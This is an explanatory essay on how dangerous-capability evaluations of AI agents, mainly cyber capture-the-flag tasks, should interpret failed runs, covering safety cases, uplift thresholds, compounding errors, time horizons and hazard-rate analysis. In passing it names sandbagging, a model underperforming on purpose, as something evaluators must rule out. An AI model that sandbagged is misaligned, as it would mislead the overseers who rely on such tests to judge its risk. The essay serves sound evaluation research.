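# When AI agents fail at harmful tasks they know how to do: telling missing knowledge from poor execution

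## What a failed agent run can mean

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. The model only produces text. Software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and feeds the output back to the model for the next step. The prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model are called the scaffold, or sometimes the "harness".

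Companies and government institutes use agents to test whether a new model is dangerous. In an autonomous harmful-task evaluation, the evaluator places an agent in an isolated computer environment, gives it a goal that would cause harm in the real world, or a stand-in for one, and lets it work without help. Cybersecurity tasks suit these evaluations because they are easy to score. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, the agent succeeds if it finds a string of characters hidden in a target system.

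When an agent fails at a harmful task, the developer can start to build a case for releasing the model. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and aviation write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The simplest safety case for AI is an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the model could not do the harmful thing even with every safeguard removed. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, observed that developers at the time largely relied on such arguments, whether they spelled them out or not. Inability arguments are attractive because they don't depend on safeguards or on the model's good behaviour, and because automated runs cost far less than experiments with human participants.

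Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes tests for one of the company's risk thresholds, which concerns uplift in cyber attacks. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model's help than without it. An agent built on Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges that each test a single skill, while the earlier Gemini 2.5 models solved 6. The agent also attempted 13 newer challenges that simulate whole attacks with several stages in sequence, and it completed none of them from start to finish. Based on those preliminary results, Google confirmed that the model was below the uplift threshold.

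Written out, the inference runs like this:

1. The agent failed to complete the harmful task alone.
2. So the model lacks the capability that the task requires.
3. So the model cannot materially help a person to carry out the task.

Only the failure is an observation. Each "so" needs a further premise, and the run itself does not supply it.

### From failure to incapacity

An agent can fail at a task in virology or network security because it lacks domain competence, which is the knowledge and judgement that the subject requires. It can also fail because of a generic agent weakness, which is a fault in carrying out long tasks of any kind. Four of these weaknesses matter for harmful-task evaluations.

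Tool-use errors are mistakes in operating software. For example, an agent with a year of rainfall records might pick the right statistical analysis, give the program the wrong file path, and report that there are no data.

Lost context means the agent stops using information from earlier in the run. For example, an agent translating a long manual might set a glossary in chapter one but no longer follow it by chapter nine.

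Compounding errors are small mistakes that add up over a run. For example, if an agent drawing up a household budget reads a monthly bill as a yearly one, every later total is wrong. Even when a mistake at one stage doesn't cause mistakes at the next, the chance of succeeding at every stage is the product of the chances at each. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent must choose the right skill and then use it within its permitted limits, multiplies the success rates of these two stages and estimates an overall success rate below 15% for all ten models.

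Poor long-horizon planning means failing to order the work and ration effort over the whole task. For example, an agent organising a conference might use up its step budget polishing the programme and never book the room.

Knowledge deficits and execution deficits can be hard to tell apart. A failure is a knowledge deficit if the model lacked the domain competence that the step needed, and an execution deficit if it had that competence but a generic weakness got in the way. Suppose a dough must rest overnight and an agent's baking schedule leaves out the rest. The schedule looks the same whether the agent didn't know about the rest or knew and planned badly.

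Some failures come from neither missing knowledge nor poor execution. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at 71 capture-the-flag tasks by agents built on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off the model provider's policy filter in 30%. The institute had instructed the agents to call a tool on every turn, but two of them did so on fewer than half of their turns. A pass rate counts any of these attempts that ended without the flag as a failure, just as it would if the model did not know the technique it needed.

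Concluding from a failed run that a model cannot do a task mainly requires assuming that elicitation was adequate, meaning that evaluators put enough effort into prompts, tools, training and computing budget to bring out the most the model can do. Goemans and colleagues ask evaluators to repeat this work until it yields little more and no "spurious" failures remain, METR's term for failures that are easy to fix and do not reflect underlying capability. They also want evidence that the model is not sandbagging, i.e. underperforming on purpose. OpenAI partly justified this assumption in 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company trained a version of its open model to comply with harmful requests, trained it further on capture-the-flag environments, and tried stronger scaffolds after outside reviewers had criticised the method. It concluded that the model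 fell short of its "High" level of cyber capability only after taking these steps.

A second premise is that anyone able to cause the real harm could also pass the test task. Failure at the task is informative only if this is true. Goemans and colleagues point out that an evaluator under commercial pressure to release a model may prefer tasks that the model does badly.

If both premises hold, the evaluators can conclude that the model does not complete this kind of task in the best agent they know how to build. The model may still have the domain competence, because good elicitation reduces lost context and bad planning but does not necessarily eliminate them.

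### Competence and performance

Linguists have had terms for this distinction since 1965, when Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a given occasion. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a performance error, because they know the past tense of "swim", while an English speaker who can't follow a sentence of Mandarin because they never learned the language lacks competence.

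The distinction matters most for minds that cannot explain themselves. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives an example from psychology. Babies drop their toys with no apparent concern for gravity, either because they don't know that unsupported things fall or because they have poor control of their hands. To test their knowledge without relying on their hands, psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The infants stared measurably longer at the floating objects, which showed that they knew unsupported things fall.

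The chimpanzee case came out the opposite way. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but that might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Since he failed even when he didn't need to speak, it is safer to conclude that the competence is missing. Firestone recommends treating machines as psychologists treat infants and chimpanzees, by finding the constraint that might explain the failure, removing it or allowing for it, and testing again.

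Firestone was writing mostly about image classifiers, but Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard of success under ideal conditions, without any reference to human-like knowledge. They use "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failure on a test of some competence always shows that the competence is absent. In one of their examples, researchers had found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in long sentences with nested clauses. However, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better.

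A wrong file path in a transcript (the full record of a run) is evidence of an execution error, but not evidence that the model knew how to do the rest of the task. If the run broke down at the third step of twenty, the agent never attempted the other seventeen, and the transcript may not show whether the model was competent to do any of them. *Deflating Deflationism*, a 2025 paper on whether language models have minds, sensibly argues that one may still credit a system with a competence after a failure if there is a plausible explanation of the failure that is better than the competence being absent. For an agent, that explanation needs its own support, such as a correct answer when the model is given the same problem outside the long run.

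How often a failing agent has the relevant knowledge seems to vary a great deal with the kind of task. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports tests of how models behave in teams. Among the frontier models, 62% of failures came after the model had noticed the problem, such as an unsafe shortcut that it objected to and later accepted. In tasks about sharing information, emotional intelligence and taking initiative, the figure was 12% to 20%, so an evaluator who assumed that the model had always noticed the problem would have been wrong about most failures in these tasks. Noticing a problem also doesn't mean knowing how to solve it, so even the 62% is a generous estimate of how often the models knew what to do.

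### Acting alone and helping someone

Researchers also disagree about which demands count as mere obstacles. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter-string analogies, puzzles of the form "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" One group of researchers showed that language models match or surpass the average person at them. Two critics shuffled the alphabet, saw the scores drop, and concluded that the models had no general capacity for analogy. The first group answered that the shuffled puzzles require counting letter positions, which models do badly unless they can run code. This leaves open whether counting is part of analogical reasoning or an obstacle to it.

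The same question applies to planning, tool use and memory in a harmful task, where the answer depends on who would carry out the task.

If the worry is that a model might act alone, these skills are part of the capability, because nobody will be there to correct the file path. OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, "Critical", is about models acting alone. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model reaches the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems "without human intervention", or devise and carry out a novel attack from start to finish given only a high-level goal. A failed run by a well-elicited agent is therefore good evidence that the model is below the threshold, whatever caused the failure. That evidence can go out of date quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI could no longer rule out that its Astra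 model had Critical capability, and by September OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra met the threshold.

Other thresholds concern what a person could do with a model's help. In the safety documentation for its ChatGPT agent product, OpenAI defined High capability in biology by whether the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. Anthropic likewise judged Claude Sonnet 5 separately on automating AI research, based on automated evaluations, and on uplift to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons. When the danger comes from a person using a model, a failed run by the agent alone is much weaker evidence that the model falls below the threshold, because the person may supply what the agent lacked.

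If an agent reliably completes four stages of a five-stage project but fails the fifth every time, its end-to-end success rate, the rate at which it finishes the whole task alone, is zero. But if each stage would take a team one week, a team using the agent could still save up to four of the five weeks by doing the fifth stage itself.

Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro comes close to this situation. It says the cyber tests aim to estimate how far the model would cut an attacker's costs, and its threat modelling puts a separate cost on each phase of an attack. It links the tests to uplift on the premise that AI reduces the resources an attack needs through "full or partial automation" of key skills. The model's score of 11 out of 12 on single skills bears on partial automation, while its 0 out of 13 on whole attacks bears on full automation. Google cited the second result to confirm that the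 model was below the threshold. The cybersecurity experts who reviewed the results for Google may have had good grounds for that judgement, but a model that completes no whole attacks could still greatly reduce the cost of individual phases.

People don't generally draw the parallel conclusion about ordinary work. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) found that the best models failed roughly 40% of a set of realistic workplace tasks, and it recommended human review, with a person taking over in ambiguous situations. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing a model by itself "answers a different question" from testing it together with a person, and that for dangerous capabilities, focusing on the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk. The paper offers no measurement to support this last point.

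The outside testers who examined Gemini 3 Pro on chemistry and biology found that it might save time for technically trained people but was of minimal and sometimes negative use to people with less training. A person working with a model helps only by catching its mistakes. Radpour (2026) similarly argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that an imperfect AI system can still be a useful check on people in laboratory safety, as long as its errors don't coincide with theirs. The same condition applies when the person is checking the model. A novice can usually fix a wrong file path but cannot correct a mistaken judgement about virology, and may not notice it.

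We can infer that an agent cannot help people with a task from its failure to do the task alone only if we assume that those people could not supply what the agent lacked and would get little use from the parts it completed. That assumption is about the people as much as the model. Under Goemans and colleagues' definition, a model "cannot uplift" if a technical non-expert using it still performs below the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. To establish that, an evaluator has to know how the non-expert and the apprentice would each perform without the model.

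Developers sometimes apply safeguards without such evidence. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the company's High threshold in cybersecurity, but it applied the corresponding safeguards because it could not rule out the possibility.

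## The mathematics of small errors in long tasks

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most long tasks, because a long task gives it many chances to make one. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p (its step accuracy), and any wrong step makes the run fail. If the steps succeed or fail independently, their probabilities multiply, and the agent completes the task with probability p^n. With a step accuracy of 0.95, its chance of completing a 50-step task is 0.95^50, or 7.7%.

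The same formula gives the length of task the agent can manage at a chosen success rate s. Setting p^n equal to s and taking logarithms gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so the horizon length is H = ln(s) / ln(p). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rounds this up to a whole number, so H is the first length at which the success rate drops below s.

| Step accuracy | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps | Success on 100 steps | Steps at which success drops below 80% | Steps at which success drops below 50% |
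|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% | 3 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 7.7% | 0.6% | 5 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 37% | 23 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 224 | 693 |

The agents in the last two rows would score 99% and 99.9% on a test of single steps, but the better one can handle tasks ten times as long. When p is close to 1, ln(p) is roughly −(1 − p), so the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, and halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Sinha and colleagues point out that the length of task a model can finish may therefore grow exponentially even as the gains in step accuracy shrink.

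Small errors that add up over a long task make it harder for a developer to argue from a failed run that a model is safe. If the agent failed because of such errors, raising its accuracy per step from 0.95 to 0.99 would raise its success rate on a 50-step task from 7.7% to 61%. A slightly better model could reach that accuracy, and so could the same model with a person watching the run and correcting its mistakes.

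### Two agents with the same score

Whether a person can help that much depends on how the errors are spread over the task. Imagine two agents that each attempt a task of 50 steps. Agent A has a step accuracy of 0.95 throughout. Agent B has a step accuracy of 0.999 on 49 routine steps, but only 0.081 on the remaining step, which needs specialist knowledge. A finishes 0.95^50 of its runs and B finishes 0.999^49 × 0.081, which are both about 7.7%.

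Suppose each agent has a partner who knows nothing about the subject but corrects 90% of routine slips. A's error rate per step falls from 5% to 0.5%, and its success rate rises to 0.995^50, or about 78%. B's routine steps become almost perfect, but it still usually fails the knowledge step, so it completes only 0.9999^49 × 0.081 of its runs, or about 8%.

| Partner | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
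| None | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Repairs half of the routine slips | 28% | 7.9% |
| Repairs 90% of the routine slips | 78% | 8.1% |
| Supplies the missing knowledge, repairs no slips | 7.7% | 95% |

A executes poorly and B lacks knowledge, but the difference doesn't show in their end-to-end scores. This may not matter for a danger threshold about models acting alone, but it matters a lot for one about helping novices. A careful novice working with A succeeds about ten times as often as A does alone, while a novice working with B succeeds almost no more often than B does alone. An expert who already has the knowledge B lacks might find B more useful than A.

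The numbers are invented, and the partner is idealised. A partner who catches only half of A's slips raises its success rate to 28%, not 78%. To estimate uplift this way, an evaluator would need to know what kinds of errors the agent makes and how many of them the intended user would catch.

### When the assumptions fail

Sinha and colleagues present the formula as an illustration and state its assumptions, which are that step accuracy is constant, steps are independent, and the agent never corrects itself. Real agents break all of these assumptions, and some of these violations make the formula's estimates too high while others make them too low.

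The formula underestimates the success rate of an agent that corrects its own errors. An agent that repairs 90% of its slips gets the same benefit as agent A got from its partner. If an evaluator measured its single-step accuracy before corrections as 0.95, the evaluator would predict a success rate of 7.7%, when the true rate was 78%. A person who can only spot routine slips would also help such an agent less, because it already spots most of them.

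Dependence between errors can also make the formula underestimate the success rate. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in one run out of ten and then gets half the steps wrong, but makes no errors in the other nine runs. Its average step accuracy is 0.95, the same as A's, yet it finishes 90% of its runs. Errors do seem to cluster. Sinha and colleagues found that models without a reasoning stage make more errors when their context contains their own earlier ones. If nobody repairs the first error, the run has already failed, so later errors only lower the average step accuracy.

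Unequal steps have the opposite effect. Agent B's average step accuracy is about 0.981, so it would finish roughly 38% of its runs (0.981^50) if every step were equally hard. It actually finishes 7.7%, because one very hard step lowers the completion rate far more than it lowers the average. When a task contains a bottleneck, raising the average accuracy to the power n overstates the agent's chance of finishing.

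So average step accuracy and success rate don't determine each other. What counts as a step is also unclear in real work, since one command can do the job of ten.

### Measuring task length in human time

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to do it, rather than by the number of steps. It introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it has a 50% chance of completing.

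METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates an agent's time horizon. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the UK AI Security Institute has estimated horizons specifically for cyber tasks. A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

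Horizons have grown quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes in early 2025. A year later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take that figure literally because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test suite had too few tasks hard enough for the model, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

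The human times are also uncertain. METR (2026) released a larger task suite in January with measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates for the rest. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are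 improving rapidly*.

### Ord's half-life

A time horizon describes how success falls with task length but doesn't explain why. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested a simple explanation, that an agent may have the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, measured in human working time. This is the compounding formula again, with minutes in place of steps.

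Under this model an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If T is its 50% horizon, it completes a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/T). Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that finishes half of one-day tasks should finish a quarter of two-day tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a half-life of 59 minutes implies a success rate of about 98.8% per minute.

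Under this model, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Ord also found that the exponential curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one fewer parameter. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks in sequence, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes.

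A constant failure rate per minute can't show what kind of failure is happening, because an agent might meet questions it can't answer at the same steady rate as it mistypes commands. If most failures on long tasks were slips like agent A's, a partner who caught them could help a great deal.

The human results didn't fit the model. People completed about half of METR's tasks at the 1.5-hour mark, so a constant failure rate would predict a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing subtasks that had gone wrong. He also suggested that the human curve might fall more slowly because it combines people of different ability. If each person had a constant failure rate but the rates differed between people, the combined curve would still fall more slowly than an exponential.

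Treating every minute of a task as equally hard is also a problem, because it implies that a 30-minute task offers ten times as many chances to fail as a 3-minute one. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relation between human time and difficulty for the AI. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rises steadily for longer tasks. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore advanced much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold.

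### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord changed his mind about the constant rate. He was persuaded by Gus Hamilton's reanalysis of METR's data, which fitted a Weibull curve, the next simplest model in survival analysis (the statistics of how long things last before they fail). The central quantity in survival analysis is the hazard, the risk of failing in the next moment given survival so far.

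A Weibull curve gives the probability of success on a task of length t as exp(−(t/c)^k). The scale c stretches or shrinks the curve, and the shape k sets how the hazard changes over time. When k is 1 the hazard is constant, which gives Ord's half-life model. The hazard falls over time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out.

Hamilton's estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and were about 0.37 for humans. Ord changed his mind because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, he noted, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Newer models had better scale parameters but roughly the same shape parameter.

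The shape makes a large difference to tasks far from the 50% horizon. Here are the success rates that each shape implies for three hypothetical workers who all have a 50% horizon of two hours:

| Shape | 15-minute task | 2-hour task | 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (constant hazard) | 92% | 50% | 0.4% |
| k = 0.6 (AI agents) | 82% | 50% | 9% |
| k = 0.37 (humans) | 73% | 50% | 22% |

An evaluator who extrapolated from the half-life model would thus be far too quick to dismiss the 16-hour task as beyond an agent's ability. Ord was cautious about relying on the Weibull curve, though. METR's logistic curve fitted the data slightly better, and the two curves give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the length of task that agents can complete 99% of the time. Nobody seems to have a theory that would settle the matter. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547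 papers on long tasks and lists as an open problem whether reliability on such tasks "admits any general predictive theory at all".

Each point on a horizon curve comes from different tasks, so the curve doesn't follow any single task from beginning to end. Hamilton's result therefore doesn't establish that the hazard falls during a task. If the hazard does fall, an agent that gets through the early stages is likely to finish, and a human partner should concentrate on those stages.

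### Why the curve cannot answer the question

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a horizon curve cannot reveal how the risk of failure changes within a task, because differences between tasks can produce the same curve. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

A mix of easy and hard tasks can make an agent's risk of failure seem to fall as a task goes on, even when the risk is constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% risk of failure in each hour of human work, and the other half are hard, with a 60% risk in each hour. The agent completes 65% of one-hour tasks (the average of 90% and 40%), 48.5% of two-hour tasks (the average of 81% and 16%) and about 40% of three-hour tasks. If these figures described a single typical task, the risk would be 35% in the first hour, 25% in the second and 18% in the third. The risk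 appears to fall only because easy tasks make up a larger share of the successes as tasks get longer.

Zhao proves a general version of this, in which each task has its own multiplier on the hazard. The multiplier, which statisticians call a frailty, represents the task's difficulty. If the multipliers can follow any distribution, a Weibull curve with a fitted shape of 0.6 could have come from tasks whose true shape is 0.6 or anything higher, so the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. In one simulation, Zhao held the hazard within every task constant, varied the difficulty between tasks, and obtained a fitted shape of 0.53, lower than Hamilton's typical value for AI agents. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the competing explanations, because they predict exactly the same curve.

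Running the agent more than once on each task does help. In the example above, the chance that two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed is the average of 0.9² and 0.4², which is 48.5%. A single run has the same chance of succeeding on a two-hour task, because a second run doubles the total risk and, when the hazard is constant, so does doubling the length of the task. If the hazard rises within tasks, the total risk doubles before the task is twice as long. In general, Zhao shows, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. Evaluators can measure both quantities and solve for k.

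This calculation assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Interpreting k as the way risk changes within a task also requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they were the whole task. For example, the first hour of a two-hour task must behave like a one-hour task. That could easily be false, for instance if longer tasks come with longer instructions and more files to keep track of.

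Evaluators who record only whether each run succeeded may not detect that the prefix assumption is false. Zhao proves that whenever such results are compatible with the assumption, some model that satisfies it reproduces them exactly. To test the assumption, evaluators have to record whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint, using short and long tasks that begin the same way. Zhao ran this test on two open models with an artificial calculation task, and both did worse on the same opening steps when more steps followed.

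Zhao also applied the repeated-run method to METR's data and found no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks. For the five strongest models in METR's original data set, the estimates suggested a rising hazard, as one would expect if errors compound. This result was less robust in the newer data set, where it disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. The estimates could also mean that tasks which take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for the agent, and METR's data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

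### Agreement between runs

An evaluator can still learn something useful about agents A and B by repeating runs. Suppose that both attempt many 50-step tasks, and that B's figure of 0.081 means it knows the crucial fact for 8.1% of tasks and never finds it for the others. After succeeding at a task, A has only a 7.7% chance of succeeding again, because its slips occur at random, while B has a 95% chance. If the evaluator ran every task twice, A would succeed on both runs in 0.6% of tasks and B in 7.3%, although their average scores were the same.

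METR's results look like a mixture of the two patterns. Its GPT-5 agent had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every task, six independent runs would all succeed or all fail on only about 3% of them. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that, across all of METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% if runs were independent.

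Much of what stops these agents therefore seems specific to particular tasks, though random slips also contribute. Evaluators should be wary of assuming that a partner who fixes occasional mistakes would rescue most failed runs. But task-specific failures don't show that the agents lacked knowledge. An agent that always passes the wrong options to a certain program will fail every task that requires it, yet a person who had used the program before could fix the mistake in a minute. Mixed results across runs don't rule out missing knowledge either, because an agent that doesn't know an answer will sometimes guess it correctly.

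## Experiments that separate knowledge from execution

To test whether missing knowledge explains a failure, researchers can supply all the knowledge and see whether the model still fails. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that anyone who can add could do on paper. They distinguish planning (deciding which steps to take and in what order), knowledge (the information the steps require) and execution (carrying out the steps). For example, an agent booking a flight might plan to compare times, baggage rules and reviews, know where to find each of them, and still lose track halfway through the list of flights. The term "execution deficit" is slightly broader than their "execution" because it also covers poor planning.

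### A running sum

The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total. If "river" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the correct answers to "river", "chair", "river" are 12, 7 and 19. The model gets the knowledge from the dictionary and the plan from the words, so it only has to execute.

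Sinha and colleagues tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without a mistake fell below half within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, that would have taken 69 turns.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. A turn counted as correct if the model properly updated whatever total it had reported before, so the drop wasn't just due to earlier errors carrying forward. Formatting errors were a minor cause, typically affecting around a tenth of answers, which were counted as wrong.

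The difficulty was keeping track of the total. When the models had only to look up numbers, or only to add pairs of numbers, they stayed close to perfect over long runs. When they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, their accuracy slowly declined, though less than when they also had to look the numbers up.

Larger models lasted for more turns, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked. So if a new model completes a harmful task that its predecessor failed, it may just be better at keeping track of its progress through the task, without knowing any more about the subject.

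### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Accuracy might fall during a run because the model has more text to deal with, or because that text contains its own earlier mistakes. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, chose what share of these would be wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. If every past answer is correct, a drop in accuracy since turn 1 must come from the length of the text. If accuracy drops further as the share of wrong answers rises, the mistakes are also lowering it, because the length hasn't changed.

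Both effects appeared. The researchers call the second self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. They suggest that this comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since a record full of errors is likely to continue with another error. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) describes a similar intervention on long written answers, which also showed separate effects of earlier errors and of length.

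Making the models larger solved only the length problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect on turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they still got worse as the share of errors in the history rose.

Reasoning before each answer removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models trained to reason this way. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every previous answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Prompting a model without this training to think step by step did not solve the problem. Asking models to check their previous total didn't solve it either, because they sometimes made new mistakes while checking. Deleting older turns helped, but that only works if the latest total contains everything the model needs.

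Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested whether an outside reminder could help a model that had lost track. Qwen3-8B, answering without reasoning, processed a ledger of 400 records and numbered each one, making no counting errors in 20 runs. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, the model miscounted in all 20 runs, but errors in processing the records did not detectably increase.

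In a follow-up, Serval changed one count in the model's history to a number that was 10 too high. The model carried on from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs were correct again within two steps. Anyone who can count could supply that reminder. But because it was repeated in every message, the experiment doesn't show that a single correction would have been enough.

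### How many steps models can manage

In 2025 Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up in a dictionary and add in a single reply while getting the final sum right at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. All the models had the same dictionary, so GPT-5's 18-fold lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot come from knowing more.

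These models are now more than a year old, and later experiments on other tasks have shown that the software around a model can matter as much as the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with twenty disks, which takes just over a million moves. It gave each move to a separate agent call, so no call needed a long history, and used voting to catch errors.

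Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, kept one model in charge throughout. They gave the open model gpt-oss-120b instructions for computing a checksum through 196 tool calls, each of which depended on earlier results. At 99% accuracy per step, only 14% of runs would succeed. On one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer got it exactly right. Another 71 runs produced no answer, including some that the researchers had aborted during development.

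The model's success rate collapsed when Pai and Xian removed its earlier reasoning from the context, even though the model, prompt and input stayed the same. On a second provider's servers, the same model produced only two answers, both wrong. An evaluator who had used only that provider would have recorded complete failure, although the model could do the task.

### The same steps in a longer task

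The running-sum experiments compare early turns with late ones. Zhao's test of the prefix assumption instead compares identical opening steps in short and long tasks. The model starts with a number, multiplies it by the first entry in one list, adds the first entry in another, and repeats with the next entries. For example, starting from 2, multiplying by 3 and adding 1 gives 7. The 48-step version of each problem begins with the same 24 steps as the short version.

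Zhao ran four preregistered experiments. Each used 100 new problems, and the model attempted every problem eight times at each length. Both models reasoned before answering. The second experiment used two sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses words.

| Experiment | Model | Lengths compared | Steps scored | Fall in share of runs with those steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
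| 1 | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | First 24 | 15.5 points |
| 2, same sampling setting as 1 | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | First 24 | 14.0 points |
| 2, recommended setting | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | First 24 | 12.8 points |
| 3 | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | First 24 | 9.5 points |
| 4 | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | First 48 | 31.5 points |

In the first experiment, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, but only 573 of 800 did so when another 24 steps followed. In the second experiment, at the recommended setting, the risk of an error on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% in the short task and 13.4% in the long one.

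A longer task contains longer lists and also requires more answers. To separate these two effects, Zhao gave the model the 48-entry lists but asked for only the first 24 values. In the third experiment, the longer lists lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, while asking for more values lowered it by 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. The extra instruction to stop after 24 values seems to have raised accuracy by 3.3 points, which is why the total drop was only 9.5 points.

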